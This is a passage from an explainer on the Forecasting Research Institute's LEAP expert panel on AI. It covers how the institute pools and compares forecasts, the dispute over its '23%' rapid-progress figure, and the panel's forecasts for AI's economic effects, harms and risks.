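| Middle half of the 50th percentiles | 3% to 5.1% | 5% to 15% | 9% to 30% |

Two similar ranges for 2030 measure different things. The range from 9% to 28% describes a typical expert's own uncertainty, while the one from 9% to 30% describes disagreement between experts. A quarter of the experts gave a central forecast of 9% or less, and another quarter gave 30% or more. The top tenth expected more than 40%.

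Neither range is a confidence interval for the panel as a whole. Suppose one expert gives percentiles of 4%, 5% and 6%, a second gives 17%, 18% and 19%, and a third gives 29%, 30% and 31%. The medians of their answers are 17%, 18% and 19%, which looks like near-certainty even though the three confident experts disagree so much that at least two of them must be badly wrong.

Something similar seems to have happened among the public. The median member of the public gave percentiles of about 6%, 10% and 14% for 2030, a spread of eight points. The middle half of the public's central forecasts ran from 5% to 23%, a spread of 18 points. The typical respondent was much more certain than the range of answers justified.

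### Combining uncertainty and disagreement

FRI combines both kinds of variation in what it calls a pooled distribution. This is the distribution that results from repeatedly choosing an expert at random, with a better chance for those with larger weights, and then drawing a random outcome from that expert's forecast. For work hours in 2030, the distribution's middle half runs from 7.3% to 34.6%.

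Each expert gives only three percentiles, so FRI estimates the rest of the forecast by fitting a smooth curve to them. It uses a beta distribution for quantities with a floor and a ceiling, such as percentages, and a gamma distribution for quantities with only one limit, such as investment. A beta distribution between 0% and 100% has only two adjustable parameters, so it can't always match three answers exactly. A more serious problem is that half of each expert's probability lies below the 25th percentile or above the 75th, where FRI has no answers to fit. Murphy and colleagues caution that the results may be less reliable at the extremes.

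FRI then asks how much of the pooled variation comes from each source. It measures variation by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and divides it using the law of total variance:

total variance = average of the forecasters' own variances + variance of the forecasters' means.

Ana and Ben are two hypothetical forecasters with equal weight. Ana thinks the share of work hours is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, and Ben thinks it is equally likely to be 20% or 40%. Ana's mean is 10 and her variance is 25, because both outcomes are five points from the mean. Ben's mean is 30 and his variance is 100. Their own uncertainty contributes the average of their variances, 62.5. Their disagreement contributes 100, because their means are each ten points from the overall mean of 20. The total variance is 162.5, of which 38% comes from uncertainty and 62% from disagreement.

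Pooling their views directly gives the same total. The four outcomes, 5%, 15%, 20% and 40%, are equally likely. Their squared distances from the mean of 20 are 225, 25, 0 and 400, which average 162.5.

For the real forecasts of work hours in 2030, 53% of the variance came from experts' own uncertainty and 47% from disagreement between them. Across all the questions in the first three waves that let panelists express uncertainty, 49% came from uncertainty and 51% from disagreement. Disagreement accounted for more of the variance on some questions, such as 59% on the share of new-drug sales in 2027 that would come from AI-discovered drugs.

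Because of the even split, experts would still be uncertain even if they settled their differences. The pooled forecast for work hours in 2030 has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 22 percentage points. If all the experts came to share the same mean but kept their own uncertainty, the standard deviation would fall only to about 16 points.

The 49% and 51% shares are best read as "about half each," because variance gives great weight to extreme values. For 2025, the middle half of experts' central forecasts spanned only about two points, and the median expert's own middle range was 3.5 points wide, but the pooled standard deviation was 5.7 points. A few very high or very wide forecasts probably account for much of that, and FRI's fitted curves determine how far the wide ones extend.

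A pooled distribution is also not necessarily the best forecast possible from the experts' answers. Murphy and colleagues note that combining well-calibrated forecasts in this way can produce a miscalibrated one. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, the events they call 80% likely happen 80% of the time.

Averaging well-calibrated forecasts can produce a poorly calibrated one. Suppose an event has an even chance of happening, and two forecasters each see a different clue. Each clue is right 80% of the time, and the clues' errors are independent. A forecaster whose clue points to "yes" says 80%, which is well calibrated. When both clues point to "yes," the average forecast is still 80%, but the event happens about 94% of the time, because two independent clues are unlikely to both be wrong. The average is too cautious because it doesn't account for each forecaster knowing something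 the other doesn't.

By the same logic, the pooled range for work hours would be too wide if each expert were well calibrated and they drew on different information. But people often give ranges that are too narrow, and pooling can help correct for that. The experts' information also isn't fully independent, since FRI showed them all the same mistaken baseline. The range from 7.3% to 34.6% fairly summarizes what the experts believe, but the true figure may not have a 50% chance of falling inside it.

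### Testing whether two groups differ

The median member of the public expected AI to assist 10% of work hours in 2030, while the median expert expected 18%. To check whether a gap like this could be due to chance, FRI uses the Mann-Whitney test, which compares every forecast in one group with every forecast in the other. A single extreme answer has little effect because the test is based only on which forecast in each pair is higher.

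Suppose three experts forecast 12%, 18% and 30%, and three members of the public forecast 5%, 10% and 20%. Pairing each expert with each member of the public gives nine pairs. The 12% and 18% forecasts are each higher than two of the public's forecasts, and the 30% forecast is higher than all three. The expert's forecast is therefore higher in seven pairs and lower in two.

The test calculates how often a result at least this lopsided would arise if the group labels were unrelated to the forecasts. Six different forecasts can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways. In eight of these, one group has the higher forecast in at least seven of the nine pairs, so the *p*-value is 0.4. FRI calls a difference statistically significant if the *p*-value is below 0.05. With only three people in each group, even a result where one group is higher in all nine pairs would have a *p*-value of 0.1,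 too high to be significant. With hundreds of respondents, quite small differences can be significant. For work hours in 2030, the difference between experts and the public had a *p*-value below 0.001.

A small *p*-value shows that a difference is unlikely to be chance, but not that it is large. FRI measures the size of the difference with Cliff's delta, which is the share of pairs that the first group wins minus the share that it loses. In the example, this is 7/9 − 2/9, or about 0.56. Delta runs from −1, when the first group loses every pair, to 1, when it wins them all, and is zero when the two groups win equally often.

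Delta is easier to understand as a probability. If there are no ties, the chance that a random member of the first group gives the higher forecast is

(1 + delta) / 2.

In the example, this gives 78%, or seven pairs out of nine. Ties, which are common when people choose round numbers, each count as half a win.

Murphy and colleagues found an average gap of 16% between experts and the public across the questions where a higher or lower answer clearly means faster AI progress. They describe a random expert as 16% more likely than a random member of the public to predict faster progress "than would be expected by random chance." This wording is easy to misread. A delta of 0.16 means that the expert expects faster progress in about 58% of pairs, and the member of the public in about 42%. The groups differ consistently, but knowing that someone is an expert would not help much in guessing their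 forecast.

The forecasts for driverless cars show why both measures are useful. FRI asked what share of US ride-hailing trips these cars would provide. For the 25th percentile in 2027, experts' forecasts were significantly higher than the public's (*p* = 0.017), but delta was only 0.085, which means a random expert would have given a higher figure than a random member of the public 54% of the time. The groups differed more about how far driverless cars might spread than about the low end. For the 75th percentile in 2030, delta was 0.35, which raises that chance to about 68%.

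Murphy and colleagues compared experts with the public on 68 forecasts, taken from 14 questions. The public expected significantly less progress than experts in 71% of them. This is far more than chance would explain, since at a threshold of 0.05 about three of the 68 comparisons would be significant even if the groups held identical views. But the 68 forecasts are not independent, because someone who gives a high 50th percentile for 2030 will usually give a high 75th percentile too.

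FRI does not apply its survey weights to these tests. Weighting would be unlikely to change the conclusion when the gap is as large as the one for work hours. When two groups are close, the weighted medians could differ even though the unweighted test shows no significant difference, or the reverse. Murphy and colleagues plan to add weights to the tests in future work.

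## Questions settled by the panel's own later opinion

For several topics, FRI asks panelists to forecast what the panel itself will say at a later date. When that date comes, it asks the panel the question and counts the answers. It uses this method because some topics have no published data to settle a forecast. A quarterly survey can settle a question about work hours, but nobody publishes a figure for how far AI has progressed overall. FRI also asked about AI's importance by 2040, but has no method for settling those answers.

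In the questions below, the panel's vote is the outcome, and FRI classes it as "ground truth," the label it also uses for official statistics. This differs from using the panel as a fallback when data are missing. For example, the share of work hours that involve AI is a real quantity, and panelists asked to estimate it could be wrong.

| Subject | Wave | What panelists forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI progress to 2030 | 1 | Share of panelists who will choose slow, moderate or rapid |
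| Cognitive limitations of AI | 2 | Share of experts who will call each of seven limitations serious |
| Barriers to adoption | 3 | Share of experts who will say each of nine barriers slowed adoption |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 8 | Chance that over half of panelists will agree, before 2100, that it exists |

The seven limitations came from the panelists' answers to an open question in Wave 1. They include hallucination, shallow reasoning outside math and coding, and a lack of long-term memory. A limitation counts as serious if it still constrains the economic value or real-world impact of the best systems. In January 2031, FRI will ask the experts whether they agree that each one remains serious.

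The question on barriers is less precise. Experts will have to judge whether costs, regulation and other obstacles slowed adoption "relative to popular expectations" in 2025, which requires remembering what people expected five years earlier.

### Three scenarios for 2030

The question about the pace of progress drew the most attention and criticism. FRI gave panelists three long descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. The descriptions cover capabilities, not use, so a law against robotaxis would not matter if the cars could do the job. AI has to do each task about as reliably as a professional, and the computing must cost no more than that professional's pay for the same time. The table condenses the descriptions, which Murphy and colleagues print in full.

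| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Good literature reviews, but few new solutions to hard problems | Automated labs with human assistants make fast but incremental advances | Years of research take days, weeks or months |
| Freelance software | About half of 8-hour jobs | Almost all jobs of up to 5 days | No human does better than AI |
| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels that need only normal editing | Novels of Pulitzer Prize caliber |
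| Driving | No car can drive itself everywhere | Robotaxis go wherever a human driver can | Robotaxis are 99.9% safer than human drivers and can go off-road |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes, slowly and with some help | Do the same in any US home, as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |

The rapid scenario requires extremely capable AI. A robotaxi that is 99.9% safer than a human driver would have one crash for every thousand that people have over the same distance. One AI system writes a prize-caliber novel, turns it into a film, negotiates the contracts and launches the marketing campaigns. Other AI agents run the publishing company and the film studio as well as highly competent chief executives would.

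The slow scenario also includes progress, such as robots that unload dishwashers. That is hard to reconcile with the summary by Murphy and colleagues, which described the scenario as a plateau close to current levels. Panelists could not choose "none of these," and FRI told them to pick the best overall match, so someone who expected no progress at all would still choose slow.

### What the panel answered

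FRI asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario (slow, moderate or rapid) "as best matching the general level of AI progress" at the end of 2030. On average, experts expected 28% to choose slow and 23% to choose rapid, which leaves about 49% for moderate. Superforecasters expected 14% to choose rapid, and the public expected 26%. This is one of the few questions on which the public expected faster progress than the experts did.

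The middle half of experts expected between 10% and 30% of the panel to choose rapid, and the top tenth expected at least 50%. Those who gave high figures pointed to the steady growth in the length of the software tasks that AI could complete, and to the chance that AI would speed up its own development. Those who leaned toward slow progress doubted that systems built like today's could meet even the moderate description. Robotics was the limitation panelists agreed on most. One roboticist expected sensor problems and communication delays to hold robots back "regardless of how good the brain is."

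### The dispute over the 23%

The main text of FRI's November 10, 2025 paper treated a proportion as a probability when it reported that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of the world most closely matching the rapid scenario. Experts had forecast the proportion of panelists who would choose each scenario, as the appendix correctly stated.

The probability a forecaster gives a scenario can be very different from the share of panelists they expect to choose it. A forecaster might be sure that the moderate scenario will happen, and so give the rapid scenario a 0% chance, but still expect 20% of panelists to choose rapid because people will disagree about what they are seeing. The forecaster's correct answer to FRI's question would then be 20%.

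A forecaster who isn't sure what will happen has to average over the possibilities. If *p* is the chance of rapid progress, the expected share of panelists choosing rapid is

*p* × (share if progress is rapid) + (1 − *p*) × (share if it is not).

Three forecasters with quite different beliefs could all arrive at 23%.

| Chance of rapid progress | Share choosing rapid if it happens | Share choosing rapid if it doesn't | Expected share |
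|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Any | 23% | 23% |
| 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |

Only the forecaster in the second row, who expects the panel to be unanimous and right, gives an answer that can be read directly as a probability. Another forecaster's answer could still match the probability by chance, if errors in the panel's judgment cancelled out. The averaging assumes that FRI scores answers by squared error, as it usually does. If FRI used absolute error instead, the third forecaster should report 5%, the share in the more likely case.

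The criticism began on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in that movement. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) first objected on November 14 that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress. One of the paper's authors, speaking personally and not for FRI, replied that other people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The author agreed that the paper should have described the 23% as the chance that the rapid scenario would be the *best match* of the three, but defended calling it a probability, arguing that a panel's pooled judgment can stand in for the truth.

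On November 20, Bouchard added the objection about shares, using an analogy to elections. A candidate who is forecast to win 55% of the vote might have a 70% or 90% chance of winning, rather than a 55% chance.

Another forum member continued the argument with FRI and by December 6 had published a detailed breakdown distinguishing three questions: how likely rapid progress is, how likely the panel is to choose rapid more often than the other scenarios, and what percentage of the panel will choose it. FRI had asked for the percentage, described the question in a footnote as being about the panel's likely choice, and reported the result as the chance of rapid progress. The critic argued that if the researchers could mix these up, so could people working through several pages of scenarios. One respondent, a superforecaster, said on the forum that he had misread the question in this way.

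Some of the written reasons in FRI's paper also suggest that respondents interpreted the question differently. One wrote that the rapid scenario "essentially describes AGI, and my median timeline for that is 2030," which is about the world, not the panel. Another, who expected rapid progress in most areas, predicted that opinion would "remain divided regardless of actual capabilities." The published average probably mixes answers to different questions, and rewording the question now can't separate them.

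By December 2, FRI had corrected the paper and its own forum post. The revised paper says the average expert thinks 23% of panelists "will say the state of AI most closely mirrors" the rapid scenario. It still contrasts this figure with AI company leaders' predictions as evidence that the experts expect slower progress.

That conclusion is better supported than the original wording was. If an expert believed that at least half the panel would recognize rapid progress if it happened, an expected share of 23% implies at most a 46% chance of rapid progress, because half of 46% is 23%. Experts who misread the question and gave a probability of 23% were also below 50%. So the typical expert thought the rapid scenario less likely than not, but the survey can't show whether that expert's figure was 5%, 23% or 40%.

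Ezra Karger, the paper's corresponding author, similarly told the critic that each of the paper's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence and that the correction had no large effect on them. The critic accepted that the error did not invalidate the rest of the report. But the 23% was one of its most quotable results, and many readers wanted the information it seemed to provide.

### Are such questions worth asking?

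The best argument for these questions is that counting the panel's later votes makes it possible to score forecasts of vaguely defined outcomes. If FRI asked for the chance of rapid progress without a later vote, panelists could disagree in 2030 about whether it had happened, and nobody could show whose forecast had been better.

A panel's judgment may also be more reliable than any one member's. Karger gave the example of Bob, a stubborn expert who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Asking Bob what his colleagues will say could be more useful than asking for his own opinion, and FRI can reward him for an accurate prediction. People may also speak more frankly about what others think than about their own unpopular views.

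But Bob's single answer combines his view of AI with his view of his colleagues. An expert who expects half the panel to choose rapid may think rapid progress has a 50% chance and everyone will judge it correctly, or may think it has already been ruled out but half the panel will choose it anyway. A good score would therefore depend partly on knowing one's peers. The panelists' later votes could also be biased. Someone who spent five years predicting rapid progress may be quicker to see it, and there will be no outside fact to check the vote against. FRI hopes to encourage honest votes by comparing each person's answer with other people's, but it had not chosen a method when the paper came out.

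The outcome also depends on who is still on the panel. If 30 of 100 panelists would choose rapid, and 30 of the other 70 leave before the vote, the share choosing rapid rises from 30% to 43%. To preserve the mix of professions, FRI will recruit a new panel of 40% computer scientists, 10% economists, 15% industry staff and 35% policy experts if the current one changes significantly or is no longer available. For the question on limitations, it will first try reweighting the answers. Neither method would correct for a loss of skeptics within each profession.

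The target mix matches FRI's description of the panel in Wave 1, but over the first three waves only 22% of the experts were computer scientists and 20% were economists. A strict reading of the rule would therefore require FRI to assemble a panel with a different mix from the actual one.

The forum critic proposed asking three questions instead: how likely each scenario is, how likely the panel is to choose each one most often, and what share of the panel would agree with the forecaster if progress turned out to be rapid. FRI could score the answers to the two questions about the panel and use the first question to learn what people believe. But the survey would be longer, and the author who replied to Bouchard warned that extra length can make answers worse.

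In Wave 8, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI in a clearer form, as the probability that more than half of panelists would agree that AGI exists. The answer is then a probability, although still one about a vote. (The same wave also asked when the rapid scenario would arrive.) But under a majority rule, a few people can decide the result. If 52 of 100 panelists agree that AGI exists, replacing three of them with skeptics turns a yes into a no, whereas a forecast of the percentage would be off by only three points.

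The question still combines several kinds of AI progress in a single vote. By 2030, AI might outperform every freelance programmer and do years of research in weeks while robots still struggle with a dishwasher. Two panelists could agree on all of that and vote differently, one for rapid because of the science and the other for moderate because of the robots. FRI acknowledged in the question that progress might be uneven and asked for the best match "in sum," without saying how much weight each area should get. Separate votes on research, software, creative work and robotics would show whether panelists disagreed about what AI could do or only about which scenario best described it.

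## What the panel expects of AI's use, economic effects and harms

FRI can settle most of its questions about AI's use and economic effects with published figures instead of a panel vote. The median expert expects large increases in nearly all of these figures by 2030, though mostly from a low starting point.

| Measure | Starting point | Median expert for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of US electricity use | 1% | 7% |
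| Global private investment in AI | $130 billion (2024) | $260 billion |
| World capacity of very large data centers | 36 GW (2024) | 92 GW |
| Adults who use AI for companionship every day | 6% | 15% |
| AI-related papers in three sciences | About 3% (2022) | 25% to 30% |
| Value of top AI companies per employee | $14.2 million (2025) | $20 million |

### Electricity and investment

The median expert expects AI to use 4% of US electricity in 2027, 7% in 2030 and 12% in 2040. Murphy and colleagues note that 7% is about one and a half times what all US data centers use today, including for non-AI work. For 2030, the middle half of experts gave central forecasts of 5% to 10%, and even 5% would be a fivefold rise. For 2040, the middle half gave central forecasts of 8% to 20%.

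According to LEAP's Wave 2 report, panelists with high forecasts pointed to competition with China and to the money that technology companies had already committed to data centers. Those with low forecasts doubted that developers could get enough chips, permits and transmission lines, or that companies losing money on AI would keep building.

The two sides also disagreed about efficiency. Low forecasters expected better chips and leaner models to save power. High forecasters thought cheaper computing would lead people to use more of it, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. Several low forecasters also pointed out that AI's share of total electricity consumption could stay flat while its own use grows, if electric cars push up the total.

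The 7% looks high next to the projections that some panelists cited. One quoted the Boston Consulting Group's figure of 7.5% in 2030, but that covers all data centers. Under that projection, AI would have to use nearly all of data centers' electricity to reach 7%, and today it uses about a fifth. The median expert may expect faster growth than the consultants did. Some panelists may also have used a projection for all data centers as their forecast for AI.

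In Wave 4, which ran from November 20 to December 20, 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the capacity of "hyperscale" data centers, those of at least 100 megawatts, enough for about 100,000 households. The median expert forecast 92 gigawatts worldwide by the end of 2030, which would require adding the equivalent of 560 minimum-size centers in six years. That figure is within the International Energy Agency's projected range of 62 to 108 gigawatts. Superforecasters expected 86 gigawatts and the public 83.

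The investment forecast is more modest, since doubling from $130 billion to $260 billion in six years takes growth of only 12% a year. The median expert saw a one-in-four chance that investment would be $175 billion or less, and the same chance that it would reach $400 billion. These sums are small for an industry forecast to use seven times its present share of the country's electricity, probably because the data series, from Our World in Data, counts only certain private equity deals. It leaves out spending by publicly traded companies and the cost of building data centers, which is where much of the money goes. The forecast is therefore a poor guide to total spending on AI.

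### Companionship and science

The median expert expects 15% of adults to report using AI at least once a day for companionship, emotional support, social interaction or a simulated relationship by 2030, and 30% by 2040. This definition covers both someone who asks a chatbot for reassurance every evening and someone who regards one as a partner, so the 30% can't be read as the share of adults who will have an AI partner.

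FRI asked the panel what share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine would be "AI-engaged" in 2030. A 2024 study estimated that the share was about 3% in 2022, having grown eight- to fourteenfold since 1985. The median expert expected about 25% in physics and 30% in the other two fields, so the share would grow by roughly the same factor in eight years as it had in the previous 37. The experts disagreed widely, with a tenth expecting less than 10% and another tenth expecting more than 70%.

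Much of that disagreement concerned how researchers write about their methods. The study looks for mentions of AI in papers' abstracts. Some low forecasters expected AI to become so common that scientists would no longer mention it there, just as they don't mention using a computer. High forecasters replied that large publishers increasingly require authors to disclose AI use, though the disclosure may appear only in the body of the paper. A low figure in 2030 could therefore mean that few scientists use AI, or that nearly all of them use it but don't mention it in their abstracts.

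High forecasters also stressed AI's value in medical imaging and in searching for new materials, which involve large amounts of data and many combinations to try. Low forecasters noted that many medical papers report observational studies, for which they considered existing statistical methods more reliable. They also noted that theoretical physicists are conservative about what they put in an abstract.

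### Jobs and technology companies

The median expert expects the number of white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2% between January 2025 and December 2030. If the recent trend continued, growth would be 6.8%. The middle half of the experts' forecasts range from a fall of 4% to a rise of 5%, so at least three-quarters of the experts expect growth below the trend.

FRI did not ask how much of the shortfall AI would cause. Some experts expected AI to eliminate white-collar jobs, but an expert who expected a recession could have given the same number. Whatever the cause, the forecast is far from the predictions of some company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in May 2025 that AI could raise overall unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years.

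In Wave 4, the panel expected entry-level hiring in the technology industry to remain weak. People with no more than a year of experience made up 15% of new hires at the 15 top technology companies in 2019 and 2023, but only about 7% by the time of the survey. The median expert expected the share to stay close to that level through 2040. Some panelists thought companies would use AI and outside contractors to do work they had once given to beginners, while others blamed the wider economy. Superforecasters forecast a slightly higher share for 2040 than experts did, at 10% compared with 7.8%.

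The median expert also expected the stock-market or private value of top AI companies to rise from $14.2 million per employee in 2025 to $20 million in 2030 and $32 million in 2040. The 40% rise by 2030 is about 7% a year, which is unremarkable for the value of successful companies. The range of uncertainty for 2026 was wider than the expected growth by 2030, as experts saw a one-in-four chance of $13 million or less and the same chance of $21 million or more.

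The ratio is hard to interpret because it can rise for two different reasons. Some panelists thought investors were inflating a bubble, while others expected AI agents to let companies earn much more without hiring more people.

### FRI's separate study of the US economy

LEAP's questions about jobs don't cover how the economy would change if AI advanced quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) summarizes a larger study that does. The institute's researchers worked with colleagues from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Yale, Stanford and the University of Pennsylvania. Between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The economists included specialists in AI and in technological change, and prominent figures from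 other fields, including Nobel laureates. As in LEAP, the researchers reweighted the answers.

For each question, respondents first gave an unconditional forecast, based on whatever AI progress they expected. They then gave one that assumed rapid progress by 2030, in a scenario much like LEAP's.

The economists expected AI to improve a great deal but the economy to change rather little. On average, they gave moderate AI progress a 47% chance and rapid progress 14%. Yet the median economist's unconditional forecast for annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP) in 2050 was 2.5%. Their forecasts for 2030 were somewhat higher than most government and private forecasts, which are close to 2%.

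Their written reasons help explain the combination. Electricity, cars and personal computers were in widespread use for decades before they clearly raised productivity. Power stations, data centers and robot factories take years to build. An aging population, lower immigration and trade wars could cancel some of the gains. One LEAP expert added that bottlenecks matter more as everything around them speeds up, just as a blockage in the Suez Canal costs more when the world ships more goods. If AI did most of a job in minutes, the remaining human steps would determine how long the job took.

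The forecasts for rapid progress were higher, but still in line with history. The median economist expected annual growth of 3.5% in 2050, a rate the United States last exceeded over a full decade between 1992 and 2001. One extra percentage point of growth a year would produce an economy of $54.7 trillion in 2050 instead of $43.7 trillion, a difference of 25%.

Under rapid AI progress, economists expected labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. They attributed about half of the fall to AI, equivalent to about 10 million jobs. Even without assuming rapid progress, the median economist expected participation to fall to about 58% by 2050, well below the 62.2% that the Congressional Budget Office projects.

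The economists forecast unemployment of only about 6% in the rapid-progress scenario. There could still be a large loss of work, because people who have stopped looking for a job don't count as unemployed. The median respondent also expected the richest tenth of Americans to own 80% of the country's wealth by 2050 in that scenario, a share they last held in 1939.

Economists were far less sure about a world of rapid progress than these medians suggest. Their 80% range for growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7%. Some of those who wrote about extreme outcomes imagined a collapse or a war, and others imagined a society where most people no longer worked.

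The study also covered six policies. Economists most favored retraining for workers who lose jobs at high risk of automation, with 72% in support. They expected it to add about 2.8 million people to the labor force if AI progress was rapid, but gave it only a 10% chance of becoming law. Only 14% of economists supported a job guarantee, compared with 57% of the public.

#### How the study compares with LEAP

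The study's economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance, while LEAP's experts had answered 23%. This difference probably doesn't show that economists are more skeptical of AI. LEAP's 23% is the share of the panel's later vote that the experts expected rapid progress to receive, whereas FRI reports the study's figures as direct probabilities. The AI experts in the study gave moderate and rapid progress a combined chance of 62%, almost the same as the economists' 61%. LEAP also found only small differences between professions.

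The two groups do seem to be further apart on growth. In LEAP's Wave 10, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about growth in all advanced economies under rapid progress. The median expert answered 5% for 2050, compared with 3.5% from the economists for the United States alone. LEAP's experts gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%. The economists gave the same chance of growth of at least 7%, if their 80% range leaves equal chances at both ends. The gap may arise because economists, who have only a quarter of the weight in LEAP's expert forecasts, are more influenced by how rarely rich countries have sustained high growth. Several economists in the study made that argument about double-digit growth.

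### Robots and automated forecasting

Wave 7 dealt with robotics, but FRI had already touched on the subject in Wave 2, when it asked what percentage of experts would call various weaknesses of AI "serious" at the end of 2030. For embodiment, which means acting in the physical world, the median expert's answer was 50%. Few questions divided the panel more, with a tenth of the experts answering below 20% and another tenth above 90%.

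Optimists counted Waymo's driverless taxis as robots and saw them as proof that machines can navigate real places. Pessimists replied that robots lack training data. Language models can learn from existing text, but developers have to put robots to work in real settings to collect data on physical tasks, which is difficult on a large scale. Many doubted that robots would cope with farms and building sites, which are less predictable.

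The median expert expected 55% of the panel to call metacognition a serious weakness, the highest figure for any weakness. Panelists used the word to mean a system's ability to recognize what it doesn't know, correct itself and keep learning. They were less worried about long-term memory, at 20%, because engineers already had several partial solutions.

Wave 5, on security and geopolitics, included a question about AI's forecasting skill. According to Good Judgment, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2033.

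Superforecasters who gave early dates often thought the result would mean little. The human score dates from a single round in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Many questions concern weather, sports or share prices, where quick access to data helps. ForecastBench also tests several systems every two weeks, and one respondent pointed out that a system would eventually pass by luck with enough attempts. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* described the contest as roughly even.

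### A harmful event by 2050

In Wave 9, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that AI would drive an event that killed at least 50 people or caused $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

Both experts and superforecasters saw a 50% chance that such an event, if it ever occurs, will happen by 2035, and a 25% chance that it will happen by 2031. Multiplying the experts' medians gives a rough overall probability of 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031. Panelists most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

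The threshold for deaths is low. A single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, so an expert could think such an event very likely without believing that AI endangers civilization. The forecast also covers nearly 25 years, during which AI may spread into many systems that already fail sometimes.

The median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict a new AI system's release on safety grounds by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Those who expected a restriction early cited Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected one later thought governments would have less need to step in if companies held back risky models themselves.

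### Risks and benefits if progress is rapid

For most of the other questions in Waves 9 and 10, the panel gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid progress by 2030. The experts expected rapid progress to bring greater dangers and greater benefits.

| Median expert's forecast | Latest figure | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | – | 2% | 10% |
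| US cybercrime losses in 2031 | $21 billion (2025) | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from three diseases in 2050 | 2.5 million (2023) | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

A "catastrophe" here means the loss of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance that AI would directly cause one by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. FRI describes the difference as roughly fivefold, which fits the forecasts for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 it is more than twelvefold, from 0.08% to 1%. Few people, however, can reliably tell such small probabilities apart.

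The experts gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 under rapid progress, including the 10% from AI. FRI also calculated AI's share of the total risk for each respondent, and the median was about two-thirds under rapid progress and 30% under slow progress. Since the experts gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe under slow progress, a 30% share implies a total risk of just under 7%. The risk from everything except AI is therefore about 5% in both scenarios, as if the experts had added the risk from AI to a fixed risk from other causes. Some rejected separating the two, because they expected AI to be involved in almost any future catastrophe.

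Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress raises the risk by giving governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a tenth of humanity would be killed. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before that happened.

Experts were also more worried about democracy when they assumed rapid AI progress. The Economist Intelligence Unit currently classes two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian, and the median expert expected the number to stay at about two through 2040. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least four would be authoritarian by then. Those who gave higher forecasts argued that AI would improve surveillance and censorship tools.

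The median expert evidently expected growth in cybercrime losses to slow, even if AI progressed rapidly. Losses reported to the FBI doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, an increase of about 27% a year. At that rate, they would reach about $87 billion in 2031. The median forecast under rapid progress was $70 billion, which requires growth of 22% a year. Forecasters who predicted high losses expected deepfakes and personalized messages to make fraud easier and thought that defenders would struggle to keep up.

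These questions also show why the gap between forecasts for two scenarios doesn't isolate the effects of AI. Experts forecast fraud losses of $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress through 2030 turned out to be slow, and $31 billion if it turned out to be rapid. The survey closed on June 10, 2026, more than five months into the year, and AI systems that won't exist until 2030 can't cause losses in 2026. Respondents probably reasoned that if progress through 2030 were rapid, it would already be faster in 2026. They may have made similar inferences about wars, government policy or economic growth when answering the other questions.

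The panel forecast the largest benefits in health. The three diseases in the table are tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria. Many panelists doubted that new AI-discovered treatments would reduce deaths from these diseases much in the near term, because the deaths occur mainly where health care is poor. Several thought AI could instead help by reducing poverty. On life expectancy, optimists expected AI to tackle the main causes of death in ways that most Americans could afford, while others expected the rich to gain most.

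Poorer countries also did less well in the forecasts of economic growth. Advanced economies have grown by about 2% a year for two decades, so 5% growth would more than double that rate. For emerging and developing economies, the median expert expected growth of about 6% in 2050 under rapid progress, compared with 4.4% in 2025 and nearly 6% a year in the 2000s. Some panelists feared that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries, and that poor countries would lose their usual way of moving workers into more productive jobs.

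FRI also asked how much money US chatbot users would need, on average, to give up AI for a month. The median expert said about $450 for 2026 and $1,500 for 2030 under rapid progress. These averages depend strongly on a few heavy users who would demand very large payments. Forecasters who gave low figures expected downward pressure on the average as more casual users joined.

Panelists expected people to become only slightly happier by 2040. In 2025, the average person worldwide rated their life at 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10. Median forecasts for 2040 were mostly 5.5 or 5.6, whatever the pace of AI progress. Panelists noted that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the COVID-19 pandemic had moved the global average much. Some also expected the wealth from AI to go to a few people, or thought that AI would leave many without a sense of purpose.

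### How the public differs

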